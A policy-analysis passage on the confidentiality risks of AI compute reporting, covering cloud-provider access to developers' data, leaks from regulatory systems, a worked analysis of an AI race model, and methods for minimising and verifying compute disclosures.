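Ramzanali (2025) reports in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud market. He notes that these companies also buy from, compete with and invest in their cloud customers. He thinks that selling so many other products gives them a reason to watch what those customers do.

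The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States, used its legal powers to examine three of these relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. The companies may have changed their terms since.

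More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, such as its models, training methods or source code. Staff also found that, in at least one case each, a cloud company

- could see how many customers the developer had and how its revenue changed from week to week;
- could use the outputs of the developer's models, and planned to train its own models on them;
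- exchanged employees with the developer, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge;
- learned what computing the developer would need years ahead, and compared this to having a crystal ball.

Some of the cloud companies were thinking about their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document, from one of the five companies, mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

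The developers agreed to share this information in return for money and chips, so none of it is a leak. But a cloud company that already has a developer's models and sales figures would learn almost nothing from a notice that a training run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

Developers without a partnership reveal less, but those that sell through a cloud company's online catalog still let a competitor see how well each of their models is selling. All three cloud companies run catalogs that offer other developers' models alongside their own. Microsoft's held nearly 1,700 models in 2024. FTC staff found that at least one of the three companies tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used the results in business decisions.

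Two of the FTC's five commissioners objected to part of the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, called the section on possible effects speculation and told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. But he voted to publish the report and praised what staff had learned from the companies' documents, so his dissent leaves the evidence of access largely intact. The staff report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Its public version does not show that a cloud company used the information to damage a partner.

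Contracts and reputation discourage a provider from misusing what it knows about a customer. Owning part of the customer does too, since the provider gains when the customer does well. But a stake in one customer also gives the provider a reason to help it against competing developers, whose records may be stored on the same systems.

Moving to another cloud is slow, which weakens the threat of losing customers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

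### What a rule would add to the provider's knowledge

The table separates what a provider can learn anyway from what a monitoring rule might add.

| Information | How the provider gets it without a rule | What a rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines and length of the rental | Billing | Nothing |
| The customer's revenue and growth | Partnership contract, if there is one | Nothing |
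| Which models are popular | Running a model catalog | Nothing |
| Whether a job is training | Telemetry, if the provider analyzes it | A duty to analyze it for every large customer |
| How the customer divides its model among chips | Network records, if the provider keeps them | Longer storage, and more staff who can see them |
| When a training run should end | Regular meetings with partners; perhaps no source for other customers | A question that the customer must answer |

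The last row matters most for a small developer that has no partnership. Suppose a French company rents 5,000 chips from an American provider until the end of June. If a rule makes the company state when its training run will finish, and the date is July 10, the provider learns that the company must either extend the rental or move an unfinished run elsewhere. The provider can then charge more for those ten days than it could have without knowing the date.

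For a large partner, the same question would probably add little. Its staff already meet the provider's staff to plan future capacity.

### Stolen earnings reports

A regulator could use compute reports for purposes that developers never expected, such as deciding which company should win a government contract. An official could also take what they know to a job at a developer's competitor. Confidentiality law limits both. But someone can break in and steal the records, and the best-documented example comes from financial regulation.

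Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their accounts through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a complaint, the SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016 and copied "test files". Companies could send these before an official filing to check that the system would accept it. Some included real earnings figures that they had not yet published.

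Ieremenko allegedly passed the files to traders, who traded before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, describes one of the trades:

1. At 3:32 p.m. on May 19, 2016, a company's test file reached EDGAR.
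2. Six minutes later, the thieves copied it to a server in Lithuania.
3. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares.
4. At 4:02, the company announced that it expected record earnings for the year.
5. Over the next day, the trader sold the shares for a profit of more than $270,000.

The criminal charges do not prove these accusations. Two of the traders agreed in 2020 to settle with the SEC, subject to court approval, according to the agency's *Foreign National and American Trader Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). In the Associated Press' *Two charged with hacking SEC computers in trading scheme* (2019), an SEC official said the agency had fixed the weakness and did not believe anyone could take files the same way again.

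Prosecutors had previously charged Ieremenko with helping to steal unpublished press releases from three newswire companies, again so that traders could use them. Earnings figures were therefore also at risk when private companies held them, and storing them in the regulator's system gave hackers another target.

### What an investor could do with compute records

A compute forecast could stay valuable for months, much longer than the stolen earnings figures, which in one case were valuable for less than half an hour. Under the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly notices, a thief could have learned that a developer had cancelled a large cluster well before its suppliers' shareholders did.

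The thief could profit by trading the shares of companies other than the developer, such as its suppliers. Someone who had shorted $2.4 million of CoreWeave shares just before they fell 8% on the day of the OpenAI revenue report would have made about $190,000 before costs. News of a cancelled cluster might move a supplier's shares by a similar amount, though nobody can know this in advance.

Insider-trading law restrains honest investors, and the EDGAR charges show that the authorities sometimes catch those who break it. Insider trading immediately harms the people on the other side of the trades. A developer is more likely to suffer if investors get the information while the developer is raising money, because they could offer less or demand better terms.

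An investor may also pass on what it learns to another company it has a stake in. FTC staff noted that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Such a person may be entitled to see each company's plans, but can't forget one company's plans when making decisions for the other.

### The chemical plants' security files

In January 2024 an intruder entered a system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the rest of the US government protect its networks. The system held sensitive reports from American chemical plants on their stocks of dangerous chemicals, their weaknesses and their security plans.

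The intruder used flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff connect to a network remotely. On January 19, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with Ivanti flaws. CISA says it quickly followed the order on its own systems.

The fullest account is a Department of Homeland Security notice to Congress, which Senator Grassley (2025) attached to a public letter. The system held personal data on 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to sensitive parts of the plants. Every record contained a name and date of birth, but fewer than 1% contained more sensitive details, such as a passport number.

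Nobody has shown that the intruder took anything. CISA had encrypted the personal data, and although investigators found copies of the encryption keys in the same system, CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. CISA's director wrote in August 2024 that the agency had seen no sign that anyone had improperly viewed or removed records. But according to the earlier notice, the system was "antiquated" and gave investigators so little to examine that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence".

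CISA disconnected the system. By late April, investigators had not identified the intruder. CISA (2024) warned the participants in a letter dated June 20, nearly five months after the intrusion. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking whether anyone had taken the personal data, and he complained that CISA had not answered several of his earlier questions.

The notice also said that, unlike the personal data, much of the information about the plants might already be public. Even if individual facts are public, an attacker would save a lot of work by getting a plant's weaknesses and defenses in one file.

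The security reports that developers filed under Executive Order 14110 were a similar kind of file for AI. They would be of little use to a competitor but very useful to a hacker who wanted the model weights. If a regulator told a developer that someone might have read its security plan five months earlier, the developer would have to assume someone had, and might have to rebuild its defenses without knowing whether this was necessary.

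The two intrusions show that government reporting systems can fail, but not how often they do. Many agencies hold business secrets without any known theft, and a system for compute records would have far fewer users than EDGAR.

### Auditors who see several rivals

Dean and Larsen propose giving an auditor access to a company's job log, and that auditor might see more than any official. If one auditing firm audited three developers, its staff could learn which training methods had worked at one company and failed at another, while each developer would know only its own results.

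What auditors remember is a greater danger than the files they might copy. The companies in the FTC study embedded engineers with each other partly to share know-how. An auditor who spends months at a developer would pick up some of the same knowledge, even if the contract forbids using it. A later employer could benefit from that knowledge without seeing any documents, and the developer would struggle to prove that this had happened.

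Auditing firms depend on their clients' trust, so one known leak could end their business. This strongly deters the firm from leaking, but has less effect on an employee who is about to leave. The same dependence may make auditors reluctant to report their clients' violations. Harm from auditors of AI compute is plausible, but almost none of this auditing has happened yet, so there is little evidence either way.

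### Rival states

Contracts and another country's confidentiality laws do little to restrain a foreign intelligence service. It may hold back for fear of retaliation, or because acting on stolen information would reveal that it had access.

The date training ends is probably the most useful thing an intelligence service could learn. A model's final weights do not exist until then, so that is when a theft would be most rewarding. A list of who holds the weights, and where, would show which network to attack. Such a report could save a service that was just starting months of searching, but it would add little for one that already had good access to the developer.

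A state could also use compute records to plan its own AI program. If it learned that a rival was preparing a training run ten times larger than its last one, it might order more chips, or tell its developers to spend less time on safety tests. That would harm people well beyond the company whose plans had leaked.

### A race with three levels of knowledge

Whether knowledge of a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous is a question that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, tried to answer with mathematics. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Safety slows it down:

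score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so capability usually decides the race when µ is large, and recklessness usually decides it when µ is small.

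Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. A slightly less careful team would be slightly more likely to win, but the extra risk of disaster would cancel the benefit.

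If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that value. A weak team takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and one race in three ends in disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader sets its safety equal to the gap, up to a maximum of 1. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gains nothing by trying. Small gaps are common, and the chance of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

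Shared knowledge makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, the risk is 40% when each team knows only its own and 80% when both teams know both. If they are 1.8 and 0.4, the risk falls from 10% to zero, because the leader knows that it can be careful and still win. With these settings, shared knowledge makes the race safer whenever the leader is more than twice as capable as the follower, which happens half the time. The average risk still rises because the increase in close races is larger than the decrease in the others.

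### How far the result applies to leaks

The next table applies their formulas to four settings.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper's warning about information rests largely on a comparison with total ignorance, which is safest in every row of the table. Developers already know a good deal about themselves, so compute monitoring could not restore or remove total ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues replied to a version of this objection by arguing that teams did not know how hard AI would be to build, so they could not really know their own capability. That argument was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, because developers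 can now predict some of the effects of a larger training run from smaller ones.

The comparison between the last two columns is more relevant to leaks. Shared knowledge raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. With five teams, it makes almost no difference. Adding three competitors increases the risk far more than anything the teams learn about each other does.

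Compute records would also give a rival only part of the information needed to judge a developer's capability. Two developers with the same number of chips may use very different methods, and the rival would still have to guess how those methods differ.

The paper does not cover the case where one team learns the other's capability from a stolen record and the victim doesn't know. The result can be calculated from the same assumptions, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2. The victim still sets its safety at half its capability, so its score is also half its capability. The thief can work out that score and choose the highest level of safety that still beats it.

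Suppose the victim's capability is 1.2 and the thief's is 1.0. The victim chooses a safety of 0.6 and scores 0.6. The thief wins by setting its own safety just below 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Without the theft, the victim would have won and the risk would have been 40%. In races where the thief is well ahead, the stolen information can let it take more precautions than it would otherwise have risked.

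Averaged over all races, these effects cancel exactly, and the risk of disaster stays at 1/3. The thief's chance of ending up with a working AI rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the victim's falls from 1/3 to 1/6. In this setting, a secret theft greatly harms the victim without making the race more dangerous overall. The exact cancellation probably depends on these particular numbers, and a victim that discovered the theft would change its behavior.

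### When knowledge reassures a rival

Baker and colleagues argue that information about each other's AI development can make states more careful. A state that can't check whether others are limiting their development may refuse to limit its own, because it could fall behind if it alone held back. They observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to be retreating from ambitious rules to avoid falling behind the other country. If each government could verify the other's precautions, it would have less reason to fear that its rival would exploit its caution.

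This is compatible with the race model, because the two arguments concern different facts. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make binding promises about safety, whereas Baker and colleagues want states to learn whether the others are keeping an agreed rule.

The first setting in the table shows how much such a rule could help. If the two teams agree to full safety before either knows who is ahead, and each can check that the other complies, the more capable team wins and there is no disaster. Each team then has a 1/2 chance of owning a working AI, compared with 1/3 if there is no agreement and each knows only its own capability. Inspectors need to see only s to check that the teams comply.

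The agreement is harder to reach once everyone knows the capabilities. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it has no reason to sign. At e = 0.5, it still benefits if the leader takes more care. This suggests that a leak about capability could do the most damage before negotiations finish, by showing one side that it is going to lose. Armstrong and colleagues also see agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

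Information can also correct a false fear. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.8 and the follower has 0.4. If the leader wrongly believes that the follower has reached 1.6 and applies the model's rule for shared knowledge, it sets its safety at 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster. With an accurate figure, it could choose complete safety and still win.

The leader can also underestimate the follower. If the follower has reached 1.6 but the leader believes it is at 0.4, the leader chooses complete safety and scores 0.8. A follower that knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.8, which makes the risk about 20%. Telling the leader the truth would raise the risk to 80%.

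Whether accurate compute figures would calm a race therefore depends partly on which mistake governments make more often. Cautious defense planners tend to assume the worst, and public estimates are wide enough to let them overestimate a rival by a lot. If the true figure for GPT-6 Astra's training compute were near the bottom of the public range, a planner who assumed the top would overestimate it by a factor of 15. An official figure would remove the fear this causes, unless it also showed that the two countries were almost level.

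## Collecting and reporting less

Some of the earnings figures that hackers allegedly stole from EDGAR were in test files, which would probably have worked as well with made-up numbers. Data minimisation means leaving out data that a purpose does not need. For compute records, this means collecting, keeping and sharing only what someone needs to answer a stated question.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, shows one way to do this. A developer fills in a form about its model and keeps the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must request any items it wants. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what the office strictly needs at that time. Each disclosure therefore has a specific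 purpose, unlike those under Executive Order 14110, and most of the information stays with the developer until the office has a reason to see it.

A rule can also cover fewer companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that providers check the identity only of customers who directly buy large amounts of computing, and that they identify which customers those are from information they already hold, such as chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked.

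The table shows six ways to reduce what a company discloses about the computing itself.

| Method | What the recipient gets | What it no longer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "This run passed 10^26 FLOP" | How far past |
| Range | "Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" | The exact total |
| Slower sampling | A monthly energy total | The rhythm of the training steps |
| Delay | Last quarter's figures | Current plans |
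| Pooling | One total for several companies | Each company's share |
| Calculation on site | The answer to an agreed question | The measurements behind it |

### How much a range hides

Suppose a company trains a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and reports only that the total lies between 10^25 and 10^26. If a rival knows the number of tokens per parameter, the largest model size consistent with the report is √10, or about 3.2, times the smallest. It is ten times the smallest if the rival knows the token count instead.

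| What the rival already knows | Estimated parameters from the exact total | Estimated parameters from the range |
|---|---|---|
| The token count, 15.6 trillion | 406 billion | 107 billion to 1.07 trillion |
| A ratio of 40 tokens per parameter | 398 billion | 204 to 645 billion |
| Only that the ratio is between 20 and 400 | 126 to 563 billion | 65 to 913 billion |

The protection is weaker than these widths suggest, because the rival can guess the middle of the range. If the rival knows the ratio, that guess would be 363 billion parameters, which would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.8. For Llama, it would be only 10% too low.

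Where the ranges start and end also matters. A regulator applying a 10^25 threshold only needs to know whether a run crossed it, and a range that starts at 10^25 shows this. A range from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 hides just as much from a rival, but does not show whether the run crossed the threshold.

### One form, two levels of detail

The EU already uses ranges in the *Model Documentation Form* attached to the code. Some entries have one version for the AI Office and another for national authorities, which supervise AI products in their own countries.

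| Entry | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being "more than 1 trillion" |
| Training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months |
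| Energy for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The energy figure in the last row lets an official narrow the compute range in the first. Suppose a developer reports 37,000 megawatt-hours. If the official assumes that each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 26 million chip-hours. At 20% to 60% utilization, the compute would be between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range spanning a factor of three instead of ten. The form also includes a question about how the developer arrived at its energy figure, which it may estimate from the computing resources it used. If the developer multiplied chip-hours by a fixed power per chip and said so, the official could divide to recover the chip-hours. Keeping compute vague would require energy to be reported just as vaguely.

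The public gets even less information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must publish a summary of their training content that gives its size only in broad ranges, partly to protect trade secrets. The template has three ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Even the top range can help a rival who has a compute figure estimate the model's size. If a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pre-training, more than 10 trillion tokens implies fewer than 633 billion active parameters.

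### What repeated reports give back

A range hides least at the moment when a company moves from one range to the next, because the total then equals the boundary. Take the earlier run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and suppose the company must report each time its running total enters a new range. The total passes 10^25 on the third day and 10^26 on day 29. A reader of both notices can work out that the company performed 9 × 10^25 operations in 26 days, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. If the reader later learns that training ended 87 days after the second notice, the total comes to

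10^26 + 87 × 3.5 × 10^24 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

The final range alone would have shown only that the total was between 10^26 and 10^27. Reporting on fixed weekly dates helps a little, because the reader would then know each crossing only to within a week. But if the cluster ran at a steady speed, the reader could still place the total between about 3.1 and 4.8 × 10^26.

A single report after the run would avoid this but come too late for a regulator that wants to prepare. The EU's summaries of training content have a milder form of this problem. A developer that keeps training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. If the reported range for text rises to "more than 10 trillion", readers learn roughly when the amount of training text passed that number.

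A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a close estimate of a total. If a regulator may choose its own thresholds, it can ask whether the total is above the middle of the range, then above the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the top of the range starts at ten times the bottom, five answers narrow it to a range whose top is about 7% above its bottom. The rule therefore has to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

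### Sending out only the answer

Some rules depend on what kind of job a cluster is running. Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could find out. The provider would list the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model, collect sample telemetry from known jobs on each, and use the samples to set technical limits or train a classifier. It would then ask customers who rent such a set-up what they intend to run, compare their answers with the classifier's result, and look more closely at unclear cases.

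To minimise the data shared, the provider would keep the telemetry inside the data center and send the regulator only the class, such as "training" or "not training". Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips come to about 7 trillion numbers over 90 days, but the regulator would receive only one label for that period. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 used readings of this kind to tell training from other work with about 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions.

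The protection comes from limiting what leaves the site. The classifier doesn't stop the provider's staff from studying the signals, which may still reveal how a developer divides its model or when it retrains. A developer that owns its data center can keep the signals inside the company, but one that rents has to rely on the provider to restrict access to them and delete them promptly.

If the classifier wrongly reports a customer's job as training, quick deletion removes readings that might have cleared the customer. Keeping a sealed copy on site would preserve that evidence, but someone could steal it.

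The reported class should also give no more detail than the rule requires. Even a weekly report of "training" or "not training" would reveal a company's schedule, because the first and last "training" reports would show when the run started and ended to within seven days. If the rule depends only on whether a company trained at all, one report each quarter would be enough.

### Penrose

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a working design for collecting detailed performance data from many chips without showing who supplied it. The design is meant for chip designers, not regulators. Designers want to know how heavily customers use each part of a chip, but many customers will not reveal what they run.

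Penrose collects the data in five steps.

1. Software on each machine watches the sequence of kernels, the small programs that a chip runs one after another. It turns each stretch of 10,000 kernels into a short code, or fingerprint, that identifies the application without naming it.
2. It measures only one kernel in every 10,000, and regularly changes the starting point at random.
3. It sorts the measurements into a histogram with 128 bins. A bin might count how often the chip used between 50% and 51% of its memory speed. The histogram leaves out the order and time of the measurements.
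4. It encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that relays messages so that the recipient can't see where they came from.
5. An aggregation server adds up the encrypted histograms for each fingerprint. Once a day, the chip designer receives the totals and decrypts them.

The server can add numbers it cannot read because of a special kind of encryption. If E(a) is the encrypted form of a, then

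E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

For example, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 5, then doing a division that keeps the numbers to a fixed length, gives an encrypted 8. Only the chip designer has the key.

The server therefore cannot read any measurements, the designer sees only totals, and neither can tell which users contributed. This guarantee depends on both following the procedure and not working together. If the server passed individual histograms to the designer, the designer could decrypt them.

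The slowdown and expense are both small. On 154 AI applications, measuring one kernel in 10,000 slowed the work by 0.045% on average, though some short jobs slowed by up to 7%. Measuring one in 1,000 would have slowed the work by 7.55%. One server could handle 100,000 chips for about six cents per chip per year.

Sampling loses little accuracy. McDougall and colleagues compared complete histograms of memory use for the 154 applications with sampled histograms from 32 chips, and found an average error of 1.12%. In their simulation, 100,000 chips measured more than 99% of the kernels in up to 2,000 popular applications within about a day. The fingerprints matched the right application about 95% of the time.

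In a test with Llama 3 405B, the model processed prompts in three bursts of 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds while answering users. The histogram showed that prompt processing took 15.2% of the active time, but not that it came in three bursts. It also showed how heavily the model used the chip in each phase, which differed widely among the eight models tested. A chip designer wants that information, but a developer with a secret model might not want to reveal it.

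### Why pooling works poorly for a handful of companies

Penrose relies on many people running the same popular applications. A frontier training run may use a developer's own kernels, so its fingerprint would appear at only one company, and the pooled histogram would describe that company alone. Penrose also shows the designer how often each fingerprint occurs, so one that suddenly appeared on 100,000 chips and vanished three months later would be easy to recognize. The designer could then guess whose run it was, even if encryption and Tor worked perfectly.

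Simple totals have the same weakness. Suppose three companies together use 10 million chips and a regulator publishes only that figure. The company that uses 4 million knows the other two use 6 million. If one of them tells investors it uses 1 million, the first company can work out that the other uses 5 million. With more companies, how well the total hides each one's number depends on how little is known about the others. Even when nobody can work out the shares, a sudden rise in the total may point to the one company that has just opened a large data center.

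#### Adding noise

Differential privacy adds random noise to a figure before publication, enough to hide anything a single participant could have contributed. More exactly, changing one participant's data can alter the probability of publishing any given figure by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and ε is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

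In the earlier example, a published count of planned runs drops from four to three after a cancellation. One company can change the count by at most one, so at ε = 1 a common method adds noise with an average size of one. The regulator might publish 3.2 or 4.6 whether or not there was a cancellation. Any published figure is at most 2.72 times as likely after a cancellation as without one. An investor who had put the chance of a cancellation at 10% could raise that estimate to at most about 23%.

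The noise added to a total must be large enough to hide the largest company's contribution. The next table compares two groups with 6 million chips each, again at ε = 1.

| Group | Most chips one member could have | Average size of the noise | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 AI companies | 2 million | 2 million | 33% |
| 5,000 university laboratories | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.03% |

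The figure for the laboratories is still useful, but the figure for the companies could easily be 4 million or 8 million, which makes it less accurate than many public estimates.

Publishing the total repeatedly weakens the protection that noise provides. If the regulator publishes it every fortnight with fresh noise and the fleets do not change, a reader can average a year's 26 reports and reduce the typical error about fivefold. The simplest way to keep the original protection for the whole year is to add 26 times as much noise to each report.

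McDougall and colleagues tried differential privacy and rejected it because the noise obscured the fine detail they wanted to measure. Compliance checks face a more basic problem, because noise that hides one company's contribution also hides whether it broke the rule. Pooled figures are better suited to questions about the whole industry. Heim and colleagues suggest using them to follow trends in AI development and the demand for computing, including the gap between those who can afford large amounts of it and those who can't.

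### Which rules a coarse report can check

A regulator who receives only ranges and yes-or-no answers cannot verify a detailed rule, but several existing and proposed rules need very little detail about compute.

| Rule | Least information needed | Is a coarse compute record enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Whether the run passed the threshold | Yes, to show who has the duties |
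| A cap on a company's total training compute | Whether the total is below the cap | Yes |
| A ban on training at a certain site | Whether any large job there is training | Yes, if the classifier is reliable |
| At least 70% of compute for customers | Whether the share reached 70% | Yes, once the rule defines the categories |
| A lower threshold for models trained on biological data | Compute, and what the data mainly consisted of | No |
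| A safety test before release | Proof that the company tested the model it released | No |

The first row describes laws now in force, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists two of them. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. A yes-or-no answer is enough to identify these developers. Regulators would need other evidence to check whether the developers tested their models or reported an incident. A more exact compute total would not help, so the objection gives no reason to demand one.

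A regulator can use billing records to settle many cases that are far from a threshold. At 10^15 operations per second per H100, a customer that rented fewer than 28 million H100-hours cannot have passed 10^26 FLOP, even at full speed. One that used more than 139 million H100-hours on a single run must have passed it, even at 20% utilization. Only customers between these limits would have to supply a better figure. Training in 8-bit numbers would halve the lower limit, so the regulator would need to base that limit on the fastest format.

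The objection is stronger when one run uses two providers. If each supplies 6 × 10^25 FLOP, both can truthfully answer that they stayed below 10^26, although the run passed it. Yes-or-no answers can't be added together, so someone has to collect the totals. Penrose's method of adding encrypted numbers might help. The regulator would learn the customer's combined total, but not how the customer had divided the work between the providers.

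A coarse report can also hide differences in what developers count, such as whether they include synthetic data. A short description of the counting method would reveal these differences without giving an exact total. The EU form asks for such a description even when national authorities will receive the developer's compute figure only as an order of magnitude.

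## Checking claims without releasing the records

A developer that reports only "below 10^26 FLOP" reveals little, but a regulator may have no reason to believe the claim. The regulator could verify it by reading the developer's logs, weights and training data, but this would expose everything the short report kept private. One alternative is to have a computer check the records and give the regulator only the result.

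The verifier can't see the records used to calculate the answer, so it needs assurance that they are genuine and complete and that the computer ran the agreed program. The prover needs assurance that nothing except the answer gets out.

### Fixing the records in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer can therefore commit to a record by sending the verifier its hash on the day the record is made. If the verifier later asks to check that record, the developer must produce the exact file, because an altered one would give a different hash.

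Nobody can rebuild a record from its hash, but the verifier can use the hash to test guesses. If a record contains only "training" or "not training", the verifier can hash both phrases and see which hash matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

If each hash covers a fixed amount of network traffic, the number of hashes sent in an hour also shows how busy the servers were. Sending the hashes once a day would hide the hourly pattern but not the daily total.

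The developer can still commit to a false record, or run a job and never record it. Random checks can find false records, but finding unrecorded jobs requires separate evidence.

### Checking 300 records out of three million

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly affects this probability. In a log of three million, 300 checks would leave 2,999,700 records unopened.

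The next table is based on figures in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
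| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The verifier must choose its sample after the developer has committed to its records, and in a way the developer can't predict. Otherwise the developer could falsify the records it knew wouldn't be checked.

Sampling reliably detects cheating only when it affects many records. If a single record in three million is false, 300 checks have a 0.01% chance of finding it. The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, and 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting the cheating instead of 95%.

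Technical faults can also make honest records fail their checks. If this happens to one honest record in 1,000, the table shows that 26% of audits with 300 checks would include at least one failure. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed, with more disclosure at each stage. A fault could therefore lead an innocent developer to disclose records that a successful check would have left private.

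### Repeating the work in a sealed room

Matching a hash shows only that a record hasn't changed. To check whether the record is true, the verifier can repeat a piece of the declared work and compare the result with the declared one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to do this for AI training without showing the work to the verifier. The method builds on "proof of learning", an earlier technique for proving who trained a model.

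1. During training, the developer saves the order of the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. It gives the verifier only their hashes.
2. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each starting at one checkpoint and ending at the next.
3. The developer loads the real data and checkpoints for those segments into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
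4. The cluster hashes these files and compares the results with the hashes that the verifier already holds.
5. It starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the outcome with the later one.
6. It reports "passed" or "failed".

The same cluster can then test whether the run followed the rules, for example by checking what the training data contained or how the finished model scored on a safety test.

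Repeating even a small part of a frontier training run takes a lot of compute. If Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B into 10,000 segments and a verifier reran 300 of them, the verifier would repeat 3% of the run, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This would occupy 1,000 H100s for 33 days at 40% utilization. Rerunning 300 shorter segments would take less compute, but Meta would have to store more checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and two other numbers that training software commonly keeps for each, 10,000 checkpoints would already take up almost 50,000 terabytes.

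The repeated segment may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences build up during training. Shavit's cluster would accept a result within a set distance of the original. Researchers have found ways to exploit that tolerance to make false training records pass, and Shavit leaves a secure and efficient check as an open problem.

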